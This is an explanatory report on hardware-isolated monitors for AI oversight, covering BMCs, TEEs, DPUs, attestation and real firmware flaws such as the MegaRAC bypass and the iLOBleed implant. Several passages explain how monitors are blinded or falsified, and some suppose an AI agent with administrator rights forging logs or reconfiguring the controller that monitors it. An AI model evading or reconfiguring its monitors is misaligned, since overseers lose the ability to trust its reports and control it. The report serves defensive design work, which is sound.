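# Who monitors the monitor when AI oversight runs on privileged hardware

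## What a hardware-isolated monitor is and what it must be trusted to do

A hardware-isolated monitor is a device, or a protected part of a chip, that watches a computer from a place the computer's own software is not supposed to reach. Data centres already contain several kinds, some for repairing servers remotely and others for protecting customers' data from the company that owns the machines. Researchers have proposed using such hardware to oversee AI as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes hardware that could give regulators, auditors and parties to international agreements trustworthy statements about who is running what, where and how much. These statements are only as trustworthy as the monitor that produces them, which is itself a computer with its own software and flaws.

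### Why designers move the monitor off the host

Security software usually runs on the host, meaning a server's main processor, memory and operating system, alongside the workload it watches. An attack in July 2026 showed the weakness of this arrangement. Intruders broke into a critical infrastructure operator, probably through flaws in its Microsoft SharePoint servers, and stayed for nine days. Then, according to Symantec's *Warlock Ransomware Attackers Hit Water and Telecom Operators* (2026), they pushed a tool for disabling security software to at least 40 hosts within about two hours, and deployed file-encrypting ransomware on at least 33.

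Tools of this sort are now routine. The security company ESET tracked nearly 90 of them in active use, according to Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks*. Some shut the security software down, while others suspend it or interfere with its communications. In each case, the person watching the console may see nothing. Ron Reinfeld, who runs a security company, points out in *What happens when security tools go dark before the ransomware* (2026) that a sensor that has gone quiet looks just like one with nothing to report.

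Security software that runs on a server competes with any intruder for control of the same operating system. *ClawGuard* (2026), a proposal for detecting hijacked AI agents from a machine's electromagnetic emissions, notes that an intruder with full administrator rights can forge logs, suppress events and blind monitors that run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. An AI agent that gained the same rights on its own server could do the same. A radio receiver beside the server runs no code on it and takes no data from it, so controlling the operating system does not give an intruder control of the receiver. This protection is narrow, because the intruder can still change processor settings to make its activity harder to distinguish, and someone in the room can jam the signal.

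Size is another reason to move the monitor. Every security claim depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold. A small one is easier to protect. *BARE-AI* (2026) describes a design for detecting tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The weights take up tens to hundreds of megabytes and have to sit in external memory, where a known class of attack can flip bits. The monitor's own data takes up a few kilobytes inside the chip, where that attack can't reach it and error correction can protect it with little overhead.

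This argument only works for small monitors. Much of the hardware that data centres could use for oversight runs a full set of network services or a complete operating system. Moving a monitor onto such hardware replaces one large trusted computing base with another, and the new one often has more power over the server than the old one had.

### The hardware

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard. Administrators use it to manage the server out-of-band, meaning over a separate channel that works without the host's cooperation and, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) notes, even when the system is shut down. A BMC mostly monitors physical conditions such as temperature, power draw and fan speed, though it can also capture whatever is on the server's screen. It can control much more than it can observe. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard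 Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that an administrator can use the BMC to change startup settings, control how the machine boots and replace firmware, the software built into a hardware component and running below the operating system. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warns that attackers can abuse the same powers to switch off security features and alter data on attached storage.

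Updating a BMC can involve several organisations. When NVIDIA's researchers found flaws in one widely deployed firmware package, its supplier, American Megatrends (AMI), had to write the patches and coordinate fixes with its customers. The organisations running the servers then had to install the fixes.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the operating system and the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that other software cannot read. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP extend this protection to a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. A monitor inside a TEE can read only its own memory and whatever the host passes to it. It has no special control over the rest of the server, although it can hold keys that other systems need.

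Some developers therefore put the AI workload in the TEE, so that an outsider can check which program ran. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) cite two companies working on this approach, but note that while it can document how someone used the hardware, it does not stop a developer from running different software without the checks. Several parties also control the code in a TEE. The processor's manufacturer signs the firmware and the customer supplies the workload. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI reports in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the cloud provider often adds its own startup code, which the customer cannot control.

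A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system that can inspect or filter what the host does. NVIDIA sells a monitoring service for its BlueField cards, DOCA Argus, which reads the host's memory directly and needs no software on the host. It extracts information only from the kernel's records, according to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*. From these it can list the running processes with their open files and network connections, and flag a program that differs from the approved copy. Such records would show an unexpected program but not a harmful answer from an approved model.

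NVIDIA's *Advancing AI Infrastructure for Agentic AI with NVIDIA DOCA In-Silicon Security* (2026) describes companion services on the card that can block network traffic and refuse access to files. NVIDIA supplies the software, but the operator chooses which events the monitor reports and which programs count as approved. Anyone who can change these settings can narrow what the monitor detects.

A supervisor chip sits inside or beside an AI accelerator, the specialised chip that trains and runs models. Petrie and Aarne propose one called a "guarantee processor". Depending on where it connects, it could read the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters or power use. In their most robust design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the supervisor, so no one has to trust the accelerator's own reports of its work. The supervisor could also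 restrict what the accelerator does. It would accept new rules only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, had approved them, so the chip's owner need not have the final say.

Petrie and Aarne also consider using parts that servers already have for this job. Processors on the AI chip itself have the best access and are hard to tamper with, but their designs are generally proprietary. A network card is easier to replace and sits on the path between accelerators. A plug-in management module, which does the work of a BMC, would be even easier to replace, but it sits off the main data path, and an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

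The watchdog timer, a much simpler device, is a counter that resets or stops a system unless it receives a renewal in time. It detects only whether the renewal arrived, so if any program on the host can send one, an intruder can too. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an internet standards body's architecture for checking remote machines, describes a stronger version. This watchdog runs in a protected chip and forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh results about the system's health. Whoever sets the policy for which results count then controls the watchdog.

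A watchdog can make a system fail-closed, meaning that the workload stops when its monitor stops. In a fail-open system, the workload keeps running. The servers in the July attack were fail-open, so they kept running after their protection was gone, and the ransomware ran on them.

### Attestation

A regulator or customer outside the data centre cannot see which code a monitor is running. The standard remedy is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code was loaded and a remote party can check that statement. Attestation takes four steps.

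1. A protected component measures the code by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key. The manufacturer has vouched for that key, so the signature indicates that a genuine chip made the statement.
3. The machine sends the signed statement to a verifier elsewhere.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, the fingerprint of code that somebody has already approved.

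A machine that has been tampered with could send a statement it signed before the tampering. The verifier therefore needs freshness, which is assurance that a message or a piece of memory is current and not a replayed old copy. One way to get it is to send the hardware an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which it must include in what it signs.

Real systems load their software in layers, and attestation has to cover each layer. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, permanent code in the machine measures the bootloader, which starts the operating system, and the bootloader then measures the kernel. The kernel could then measure an application. ANSSI found that no current cloud offering let customers of confidential virtual machines check this whole chain. Providers often withhold the first piece of code from review, and the checks usually end once the kernel has started, before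 the customer's own program runs.

Even a complete chain describes only the machine's past state, which Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge can change immediately after the machine produces the statement. A nonce does not solve this, because it shows when the hardware signed the measurement, not when it took the measurement. The values might date from the last time the machine started. ANSSI adds that after startup a TEE can receive more memory pages whose contents no measurement covers.

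Attestation also identifies the code that was loaded but does not show whether that code behaves safely. An intruder may exploit a flaw in an approved program an hour after it loads, and the original fingerprint will still match. The problem is greater with AI models, because the same weights and program can give a harmless answer to one request and a dangerous answer to the next. The signing key must also stay secret. Attackers have extracted such keys from hardware, and they can use a stolen key to sign a false statement that passes all four steps.

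### Isolation, integrity and liveness

Isolation, integrity and liveness are separate properties of a monitor. Isolation means the watched system cannot reach the monitor. Integrity means the monitor is running the right code. Liveness means the monitor is running now and can still detect, report and act. Attestation mainly provides evidence of integrity. It can also provide some evidence of isolation, for instance by confirming that a TEE's protections are on, but it provides little evidence of liveness.

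A monitor can have one of these properties and lack the others, and isolation without integrity may be worse than no isolation. If an attacker replaces the firmware on a BMC, the controller is still separate from the host, but that separation now protects the attacker because security software on the host cannot easily inspect the controller. NVIDIA warns that intruders can persist in a BMC in ways that are difficult or even impossible to detect.

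A TEE can have the opposite problem. It may run exactly the code the customer approved, but ANSSI points out that anyone with privileged control of the host can shut it down. Shutting down the TEE also stops any monitor running inside it.

Partial failures are harder to spot. DOCA Argus has configurable limits on how many processes, threads and open files it tracks, and it sends a message when it reaches one. After that, it keeps running but may not track everything. It also has a message for a critical internal error that takes it offline. These messages help when part of the system still works well enough to send them, but a card that suddenly loses power sends none. The people relying on it have to know which messages to expect and treat a missing one as an alarm.

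Adding a second monitor does not always help, because one fault can disable several supposedly separate safeguards at once. This is called a common-cause failure. NVIDIA's memory monitor, file control and network filter can all run on the same BlueField card, so a fault in the card could remove all three. Petrie and Aarne suggest using guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on each and comparing the results. They acknowledge that adding processors may increase the risk that a single compromised one could sabotage the use of the chip.

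### Three adversaries

How well a monitor resists attack depends on what access the attacker has. The attacker may be an AI workload or an intruder confined to the host, a remote intruder on the management network (through which administrators reach BMCs), or an owner or insider with physical access to the machine.

A BMC has some protection against an adversary confined to the host because it is a separate computer, but it is the obvious target for an attacker on the management network. Every function that lets an administrator repair a server remotely is also useful to an attacker who gets past the login. NVIDIA's researchers found a flaw in one BMC firmware package that let them run their own code before logging in. NSA advises operators to isolate BMC connections on a separate virtual network, which reduces the number of people who can reach the controller but does not protect against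 an insider who already has access.

TEEs are designed to keep out the host's operating system and its administrators, so taking over the host should not be enough to read or alter the protected code. Manufacturers explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise. ANSSI judges the technology not secure enough even against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It still recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defence. This seems right, because they make attacks harder but are a poor sole basis for trusting a stranger's server.

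Physical access to the hardware weakens almost all of these designs. Birkholz and colleagues note that possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may choose to trust only machines on premises it considers secure. An owner can also remove a network card or change its settings. The guarantee processor is the design here that assumes a hostile owner from the start, and it needs a secure enclosure to resist one. If inspectors can visit, an enclosure that reveals tampering may be enough. But to enforce promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rules.

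None of these positions covers the manufacturer. ANSSI lists it as a possible attacker because it, or someone in its supply chain, may be able to copy the secret keys that attestation depends on. The security claims made for TEEs depend on the assumption that this has not happened.

Which adversary matters most depends on whom the monitor serves. A company watching its own AI agents controls the building, so it can rely partly on physical security. A regulator or foreign government checking on that company must guard against the company itself, which controls access to the servers and, with most of this hardware, decides when to install updates. Petrie and Aarne think that software checks inside TEEs may be sufficient for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. For agreements between states, they think such checks could provide some verification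 while more trusted hardware is developed.

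## Baseboard management controllers: the AMI MegaRAC flaws and exposed servers

Nearly every enterprise server already contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), so a data centre could run a monitor on one without buying new hardware. The BMC also has a public security record going back to 2013, much of it concerning the two protocols that administrators use to reach it over a network. The older one, IPMI, uses a login method that dates from 2004. Redfish is a newer web-based protocol that the industry intended as a replacement, but BMCs now generally support both, so an attacker can look for flaws in either.

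### The MegaRAC authentication bypass

On 11 March 2025 Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to server makers. AMI rated it 10.0, the highest possible severity score, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. Redfish includes an interface that lets a server communicate with its own BMC. MegaRAC treated some forged network requests as if they had come from inside the server and did not require a login.

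An attacker who could reach the BMC's management interface over the network could gain full administrator rights over the controller without an account or password. In Eclypsium's podcast episode *BTS #54* (2025), Vlad Babkin, who found the flaw, called it one of the easiest to exploit. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists what someone could do with those rights, including taking over the server, altering its firmware, forcing it to restart endlessly and damaging its hardware with excess voltage. No one has publicly reported an attacker doing any of these. The podcast's host, Paul Asadoorian, said the flaw opens the BMC's web interface but does not by itself let an attacker run programs on the controller. That limit does little to protect a BMC used as a monitor, because an administrator can already change its settings and switch off the server it watches.

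Many companies ship MegaRAC firmware. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) lists ten that use its Redfish interface in some of their products, including AMD, Fujitsu, Huawei, NVIDIA and Supermicro. Lenovo and HPE have disclosed affected systems, and NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists several NetApp products as affected.

AMI fixed the flaw in versions 12.7 and 13.5 of MegaRAC, but owners could not install those versions directly because AMI licenses its code to server makers, which customise it and give it their own version numbers. Each maker had to add the fix to its own firmware and release an update, sometimes separately for each server model. Babkin thinks some servers will probably never get an update because their makers no longer support them. The usual advice for a device without a patch is to take it off the network. Asadoorian said that because a BMC is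 part of the server, in the worst case the owner has to buy a new machine.

The same supply chain makes it hard to tell whether a particular server is safe. Version numbers differ between makers and even between models, and according to Babkin the only precise test is to try the exploit. An inspector who got a data centre's list of BMC firmware versions would therefore learn little about whether the flaw remained.

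On 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave US civilian agencies until 16 July to deal with it. Eclypsium searched the catalogue and found no earlier BMC flaw. CISA assessed that attackers could automate the exploit and gain total control of the affected component (reproduced in GCVE, 2025).

Very little else about the attacks is public. In its notice, CISA cites evidence of active exploitation but doesn't identify the victims, attackers or methods. A week later, Eclypsium had no evidence pointing to any group or country. Its podcast mentioned several Chinese state-linked groups, but those names came from a language model that Asadoorian had asked who might be responsible, so they aren't evidence of who was. Asadoorian also recalled someone who had worked on the programme explaining that CISA checks outside reports of exploitation before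 it lists a flaw. Somebody had therefore almost certainly exploited this one, though nobody has said how often.

Researchers had been publishing serious BMC flaws for twelve years before one reached the catalogue. Babkin suggested that attackers may struggle to reach BMCs because large data centres usually keep them on separate networks, or that earlier attacks went unnoticed because few organisations look inside these controllers. The second explanation has some support. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, HD Moore (2026) dates ransomware attacks through BMCs to 2018 and lists an implant that researchers found hidden in an HPE controller in 2021.

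### NVIDIA's audit

Two years before the MegaRAC bypass, NVIDIA's offensive security team had examined BMC firmware of the kind used in AI servers. NVIDIA had a direct interest because its DGX H100 systems rely on BMCs for remote management. The team reverse-engineered a copy of the firmware without access to its source code and presented the results at the DEF CON security conference in 2023. NVIDIA reports that the team found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits.

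One weakness, in the IPMI 2.0 login process, was ten years old. When someone tries to log in, the BMC replies with a hash, a scrambled value computed partly from the account's password, before verifying who they are. The attacker can then guess passwords on another computer until one produces the same value. These guesses never reach the BMC, so it neither reports failed logins nor locks the account. The attacker needs a valid username, but NVIDIA found that the firmware leaked those too.

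Moore points out that the IPMI standard requires this exchange, so any manufacturer that follows the standard reproduces the weakness, and no patch can remove it without breaking compatibility. Owners have to turn IPMI off, restrict who can reach it or choose passwords too long to guess.

The other findings were ordinary programming and design mistakes. The firmware encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys beside them. It also lacked memory protections that NVIDIA considers a baseline for modern systems. One loads programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker cannot easily find the code to target. Others stop data from running as code or detect when an overlong input has overwritten neighbouring memory. Without these protections, an attacker could turn a bug into control of the device considerably more easily.

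This counts against the argument that a monitor is safer on a separate computer. The controller in this audit had weaker defences than a modern operating system normally has. Much of what the team did required a BMC login, but at least one exploit worked without one.

NVIDIA issued its own vulnerability records alongside AMI's so that its customers could act sooner. Babkin suspects that some manufacturers left certain flaws unpatched because the published descriptions understated the danger.

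### Why control of the controller means control of the host

An intruder with a BMC login can use all of the administrator's remote controls, including the server's screen and keyboard, without exploiting another flaw.

NVIDIA's team used them to open a command line on the host without any host account. Secure Boot, a check that stops unapproved software from loading at startup, was off on that machine. Turning it on would not have been enough, because the team confirmed that it could also disable the check by using the BMC to alter the host's stored startup settings.

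Moore notes that a BMC is running before the main processor has run any code. On some servers, it supplies programs that the host runs before loading its operating system. Security software on the host starts later, and by then an intruder in the BMC may already have changed the machine. Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks exposed systems, warns that anyone who can control the BMC can control the server.

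For AI oversight, attacks from the host on the BMC may matter more than attacks in the other direction. Many servers have an internal channel through which the operating system can configure the BMC. Babkin says that this channel sometimes requires no password, by design. In those cases, anyone with full administrator rights on the host can also become an administrator of the BMC, without using the management network. If the monitor ran on the BMC, an AI agent with those rights could reconfigure the device monitoring it.

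Isolation here depends on a setting. Companies that rent out whole physical servers disable the internal channel, according to Moore. Their customers have full administrator rights on the host, so an open channel would give them a way into the controller. Eclypsium showed in 2019 that malicious BMC firmware could persist from one cloud customer to the next. But some BMCs have no way to disable the channel, and disabling it can remove useful features, such as sharing the host's screen.

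### Counting exposed controllers

In 2026, Lava and runZero each measured how many BMCs outsiders could reach. Both companies stand to gain from alarming numbers, because Lava sells data centre security and runZero, which Moore co-founded, sells network scanning. Their results can at least be compared with each other.

Lava's scan, dated 6 May, used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, and found 36,872 BMCs that answered IPMI requests from the public internet. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that 24,650 of them, or about two-thirds, released a password hash, though some coverage treated all 36,872 as vulnerable to the 2013 flaw. Lava judged that an attacker could recover a password from roughly a third of the hashes, using public word lists or the predictable formats of factory passwords. On 2,340 controllers, a named account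 such as "root" had a password from a public list.

The researchers also recovered the factory passwords of two current servers at a US company that rents out GPUs, the processors used for AI. They did not log in, and the company closed the exposure. Supermicro, whose hardware made up most of the sample, said it would consider longer default passwords on future models.

As BTW Media points out, Lava counted internet addresses at a single moment, not servers or customers. A BMC that responds has not necessarily been broken into. One exposed HPE login page did show a ransom note, so an intruder had evidently reached that controller, but nobody confirmed whether the server's data was encrypted.

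Moore's scan covered more kinds of device. His team ran 79 sets of Shodan searches to build a list of about 171,000 addresses, then probed each one to identify what was there. The team compared the results with devices on the internal networks of runZero's customers. The table gives the figures from his slides.

| | Public internet | Customers' internal networks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Remote-management devices of all kinds | 125,430 | 130,448 |
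| BMCs | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Devices that answer IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Devices that release a password hash before login | 23,288 (19%) | 61,817 (47%) |
| Devices open without a password through older flaws | 2,481 (2%) | 10,776 (8%) |
| Devices open without a password once the new flaws are included | 28,785 (23%) | 38,119 (29%) |

The press received different numbers. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reported that 54% of more than 86,000 exposed BMCs had at least one critical flaw, as did nearly 29% of 126,761 BMCs on internal networks. It also reported that as many as 75,000 of the exposed controllers remained vulnerable to the 2013 flaw, about three times the number that released a hash in Moore's slides. The larger figure may include controllers that could have the flaw but did not release a hash when tested.

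The count of devices that released one looks more reliable. Lava found 24,650, and two of Moore's slides give 23,288 and 24,129. These figures are much closer to each other than the two companies' counts of devices that answer IPMI at all, though they are not fully independent because both companies relied on Shodan.

Honeypots, which are fake systems that researchers set up to attract attackers, complicate the comparison between the internet and internal networks. Moore's team classified 27,796 of the internet addresses, more than a fifth, as honeypots, but Moore kept them in the totals he used to calculate the internet percentages. Without them, the share open without a password rises from 23% to about 29%, the same as on internal networks. The share with leaked hashes is still much lower on the internet, at roughly 24% against 47% on internal networks. Operators may be less careful with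 controllers they believe outsiders cannot reach, although runZero's customers are not a random sample of companies.

Public exposure may have fallen since 2013. Moore cites an academic census from that year that found about 100,000 exposed controllers, well above the number that now respond to IPMI requests, although the two counts used different methods.

Moore also announced new flaws in the talk. News reports described more than a dozen, while the slides list 123 confirmed findings in products from 31 vendors, 23 of them critical or high in severity. Some are in power equipment and other management devices rather than BMCs. Most require a valid login, but the researchers found ways to bypass the login in three vendors' products. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reported that the flaws were largely unpatched in August. runZero withheld many technical details while manufacturers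 worked on fixes.

The project examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and used AI models heavily, processing 38 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in one month. Attackers can use AI models in the same way, so firmware that was safe mainly because few people had the patience to study it will probably lose that protection.

### OpenBMC and the case for openness

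NVIDIA's auditors had to reconstruct how closed firmware worked before they could test it. OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, removes that obstacle because its code is public. Moore thinks it is probably the future of the field and lists Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies among its users.

OpenBMC has had serious flaws despite being open source. On 15 September 2026, the runZero post *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), which shares its title with Moore's talk, disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI. Some let an attacker bypass the login, and others let a user gain higher privileges. TechSpot reported that the login flaws also affected products that H3C and NVIDIA had built from OpenBMC.

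In 2021, Google researchers found that crafted IPMI messages could bypass OpenBMC's login and give an attacker full control, according to the Vulners entry. The project fixed that flaw, but five years later researchers found more login flaws in the same part of the system, whose code had been public the whole time.

Closed firmware has done no better. Moore's team found comparable login flaws in HPE and Supermicro controllers. Secrecy can also give attackers an advantage over auditors if the code leaks. MegaRAC's source code leaked in 2021 after a breach by the ransomware group RansomExx, so criminals may have had it while NVIDIA's auditors were working without it.

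OpenBMC's open code makes an audit possible, but someone still has to pay for one. An outside overseer such as a regulator could commission its own review without the manufacturer's permission and check that a published fix addressed the flaw. The review would not show that a particular server had received the fix. Manufacturers modify OpenBMC for their own products, as they do MegaRAC, and owners still have to wait for the manufacturer's update.

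### How far the standard defences would have helped

Network isolation is the most effective of the usual measures against remote attackers. Someone on the internet could not have used the MegaRAC bypass on a controller reachable only from a private management network. Cloudflare says its management networks are accessible only within each data centre, behind several layers of access control. When an earlier set of BMC flaws became public, the company still asked its manufacturers which firmware was affected, and it found and patched some vulnerable machines.

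In June 2023, a CISA directive required US government agencies to remove any management interface discovered on the public internet, or protect it, within 14 days of discovery. The NSA and CISA published hardening advice the same month.

Isolation offers less protection once an intruder is inside the management network. InfoQ (2026) notes that GPU clouds can connect thousands of servers through shared management networks. Wes Dobry of Eclypsium warned that an administrator's computer that can reach one BMC can probably reach all of them, and that attacking a thousand takes no more effort than attacking one. Moore recommends giving each controller its own virtual network where possible, so that an intruder in one controller cannot reach the others.

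Isolation can also fail by accident. Many servers let the BMC share a network port with the host. Kerner reports that after a configuration reset, the controller may obtain an address on whatever network that port uses. A separate management port avoids this. Neither network isolation nor a separate port closes the internal channel between host and controller, so runZero argues that network segmentation is meaningless when the two computers share a physical connection.

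Moore first recommends turning IPMI off and using only Redfish. This removes the 2013 password weakness and, in his view, most of the ways to attack a BMC. Turning IPMI off would not have stopped the MegaRAC bypass, which was in Redfish. Where IPMI has to stay on, Moore advises a unique username and password for every device. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reports that this also protects Redfish, because the two often share accounts.

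Signed firmware makes a later stage of an attack harder, when an intruder tries to install a permanent implant. The controller accepts an update only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Moore's team found it much easier to gain administrator rights than to replace firmware, which suggests that signing gives some protection. The checks were not always sound, though. One product tested a configuration file for accidental damage and then ignored the result. Another kept the key for checking signatures in a file that an intruder could replace.

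Some servers add a root-of-trust chip, a small separate processor that checks the BMC's firmware before it starts. According to Hackaday, it is very difficult to confirm that a controller is clean after a break-in without physically replacing the memory chip that holds its firmware. An independent check at startup could detect altered code without that step. A separate chip can also limit the damage from a stolen key. Lenovo's controllers protect stored passwords with a key held in a security chip on each board, so extracting one key exposes only that board. Moore found another vendor using a single key across all its products.

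Neither firmware signatures nor a root-of-trust chip would have stopped the MegaRAC bypass. The vulnerable firmware was AMI's genuine code, so it would have passed both checks. An intruder with administrator rights could have switched off the server or changed its startup settings without altering the firmware.

Moore's list for ordinary operators puts turning off IPMI first and closing the internal channel second. A company that used a BMC to watch an AI agent should probably close the channel first, because the agent would start on the host and might never need the management network. An outside regulator would also need evidence that the channel was closed on every server and had stayed closed, and that evidence would usually come from the controller itself.

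## HPE iLO and the Intel Management Engine: controllers that misreport or cannot be inspected

In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malware in Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), the BMC that HPE builds into its ProLiant servers. The malware made the controller report false information about itself. It is the hidden implant on Moore's list, and The Hacker News' *HP Rootkit Data Wiping Attacks* (2021) described it as the first real-world malware in iLO firmware.

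### The iLOBleed implant

Amnpardaz named the malware iLOBleed. It is a rootkit, malware that gives an intruder lasting control of a device while hiding itself. Amnpardaz had been investigating incidents at Iranian organisations since 2020, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021). The attackers had disguised the rootkit as an iLO firmware module. Reinstalling the server's operating system did not remove it, because the controller stores its firmware separately.

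The iLOBleed implant blocked firmware updates that should have overwritten it, then produced all the signs of a successful update. Amnpardaz, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*, describes correct messages and log entries, with the new version number displayed in the web console and elsewhere.

The login page of an infected HPE iLO controller revealed the iLOBleed implant, because HPE had redesigned the page between firmware versions and the attackers had not copied the new design. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces Amnpardaz's comparison of two controllers that both reported version 2.55. The genuine one had the new page, but the infected one still had the page from version 2.30.

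In 2017, HPE disclosed a critical flaw in iLO 4 firmware before version 2.53. The infected controller falsely reported version 2.55, so an auditor who compared every server's version number with HPE's bulletin would have marked the infected server as safe.

Amnpardaz told owners that looking at the interface was the best way to detect the implant, but warned that the attackers might remove the discrepancy in future. Copying a login page is much easier than modifying firmware. The discrepancy existed only because HPE had changed its design, and no one had designed the login page as a security check.

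The attackers also used the implant to wipe servers' disks and set it to do so repeatedly at intervals. Amnpardaz considered this a blatant mistake because destroying data made discovery more likely. Attackers who only wanted to watch or copy data could have stayed hidden for longer, so the lack of other public cases is weak evidence that such implants are rare.

Amnpardaz thought the attacks were costly enough to suggest a well-resourced group, but it did not name one or establish how the attackers first got in. They could have reached iLO over the network or from the server's own operating system, using an account with full administrator rights. The second route works even when iLO's network cable is unplugged.

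### Why a compromised controller cannot vouch for itself

An administrator checking an infected controller would have found that the update message, the log and the version number all agreed. The same altered firmware produced all three, so they were not independent evidence.

A controller's report is evidence that it is healthy only to the extent that a healthy controller is more likely to produce that report than an infected one. A healthy controller reports a successful update almost every time, and an infected one did too, so the report should not change anyone's estimate of whether the controller is infected. A compromised monitor's statement that it is healthy is worthless for the same reason, however detailed it is.

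Eclypsium recommends watching iLO's audit logs for malicious changes and checking its version number against lists of known flaws. These steps can help before an intruder controls the firmware, and copying log entries to another machine as they are written preserves evidence that the intruder cannot later alter. Once the implant is in place, the intruder can falsify new log entries and the version number that iLO reports.

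Amnpardaz released an open-source scanner in January 2022. It copies the firmware and compares the copy with a list of genuine versions, according to Padvish's *What is iLO?*, a page for Amnpardaz's security products. This is a better test than checking the version number because altering a module changes the firmware's contents. But if the infected controller supplies the copy, an intruder could in principle make it supply a clean one. Reading the memory chip directly avoids this problem but requires opening every server.

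### HPE's response and later protections

HPE (2022) told customers that the underlying flaw affected only iLO 4 and that it had issued a fix in 2017. The flaw let an attacker bypass the login on iLO's web server and run code on the controller. Gazet, Perigaud and Czarny (2018), who found it, had already asked in *Subverting your server through its BMC* whether iLO could resist a long-term compromise of its firmware, and studied its update mechanism to find out. They also took over the host's operating system through the controller's direct access to host memory, the same access a monitor could use to inspect the host.

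HPE advised owners to install the update. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's support site, a user who identified himself as an Amnpardaz employee objected that this could give owners a false sense of safety. If the controller was already infected, the implant would fake the update. If it was clean and up to date, an attacker could install an older, vulnerable version, infect it and make it appear current. HPE's newer iLO 5 could refuse older versions, but only if owners turned that protection on.

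The two accounts are mostly compatible. HPE described which firmware contained the flaw, while Amnpardaz described what an attacker could do to a server. Amnpardaz had found the implant only in iLO 4, but its warning was more useful to an owner trying to decide whether a particular server was safe. Eclypsium agreed that even iLO 5 could be at risk if it accepted older firmware.

Firmware downgrades are difficult to stop with digital signatures alone, because the older firmware is genuine HPE code with a valid signature. The controller also needs a tamper-proof record of the oldest version it may run.

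HPE has since moved more of the checking out of the firmware. *Embedded compute security* describes a "silicon root of trust", which builds the startup check into an unchangeable part of the controller's chip. HPE also lists checks while the firmware is running, automatic recovery and protection for logs. Its seventh-generation controller, iLO 7, adds a secure enclave. HPE includes iLO 7 in a server it sells for running AI agents, which is built around NVIDIA's Vera processor (HPE, 2026).

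This improves on iLO 4 because an implant that changes the firmware no longer controls the component that checks the firmware. Many owners lacked this protection when Amnpardaz published its findings, since more than nine in ten of the internet-facing iLO controllers that Eclypsium counted were iLO 4 or iLO 3. The newer design has had flaws too. *HPE iLO 5 security* (Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny, 2021) lists a 2018 flaw that let attackers bypass iLO 5's startup check.

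More recent flaws affect genuine firmware while it is running. In December 2023 the Government of British Columbia's *HPE Security Advisory* warned of a flaw in iLO 5 and iLO 6 that could let a remote attacker bypass the login. In August 2026 TechSpot reported that Moore had found a memory error in iLO's remote command-line service that let an attacker run code on the controller without logging in. As with the MegaRAC bypass, a startup check cannot prevent either attack, though runtime checks might detect changes an intruder later makes to the firmware.

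Another flaw from August 2026 could let an attacker make the controller unavailable. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63457* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a denial-of-service flaw in iLO 6 before version 1.78 and gives it a medium severity score of 6.5. That score may be reasonable for a repair tool that an administrator seldom needs. The flaw is more serious in a monitor, because an attacker could disable it at a chosen moment, even without being able to read or change anything on it.

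### The Intel Management Engine

Investigators of iLOBleed could eventually compare the controller with a genuine copy, but owners of computers with Intel's Management Engine have had much less to compare. The engine is a small separate computer inside the chipset, the group of chips that connects a processor to the rest of the machine. Intel has included it in nearly all its PC platforms since 2008, and its servers have a version called Server Platform Services.

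The engine has its own processor and firmware. According to a paper by the security company Embedi, it can read and write all of the computer's main memory, including a block reserved for the engine and isolated from the main processor. It also has its own connection to the network hardware. On business PCs, the engine runs Active Management Technology (AMT), which gives administrators much the same remote control as a BMC does on a server.

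A designer of AI oversight might want the one-way view of the host that the Intel Management Engine has, but this also prevents the computer's owner from checking the engine with ordinary software.

*Intel AMT Stealth Breakthrough* (Evdokimov, 2017), a Black Hat conference talk, listed the obstacles to inspecting the Intel Management Engine. Nobody outside Intel knew the contents of the engine's permanent startup code on production machines. Intel had compressed part of the firmware in a way that outsiders could not fully decode. It had not documented the protocol for communicating with the engine, and outsiders could not access the engine's memory. Researchers had worked around some of these obstacles by reconstructing parts of the protocol and the compression scheme for older versions.

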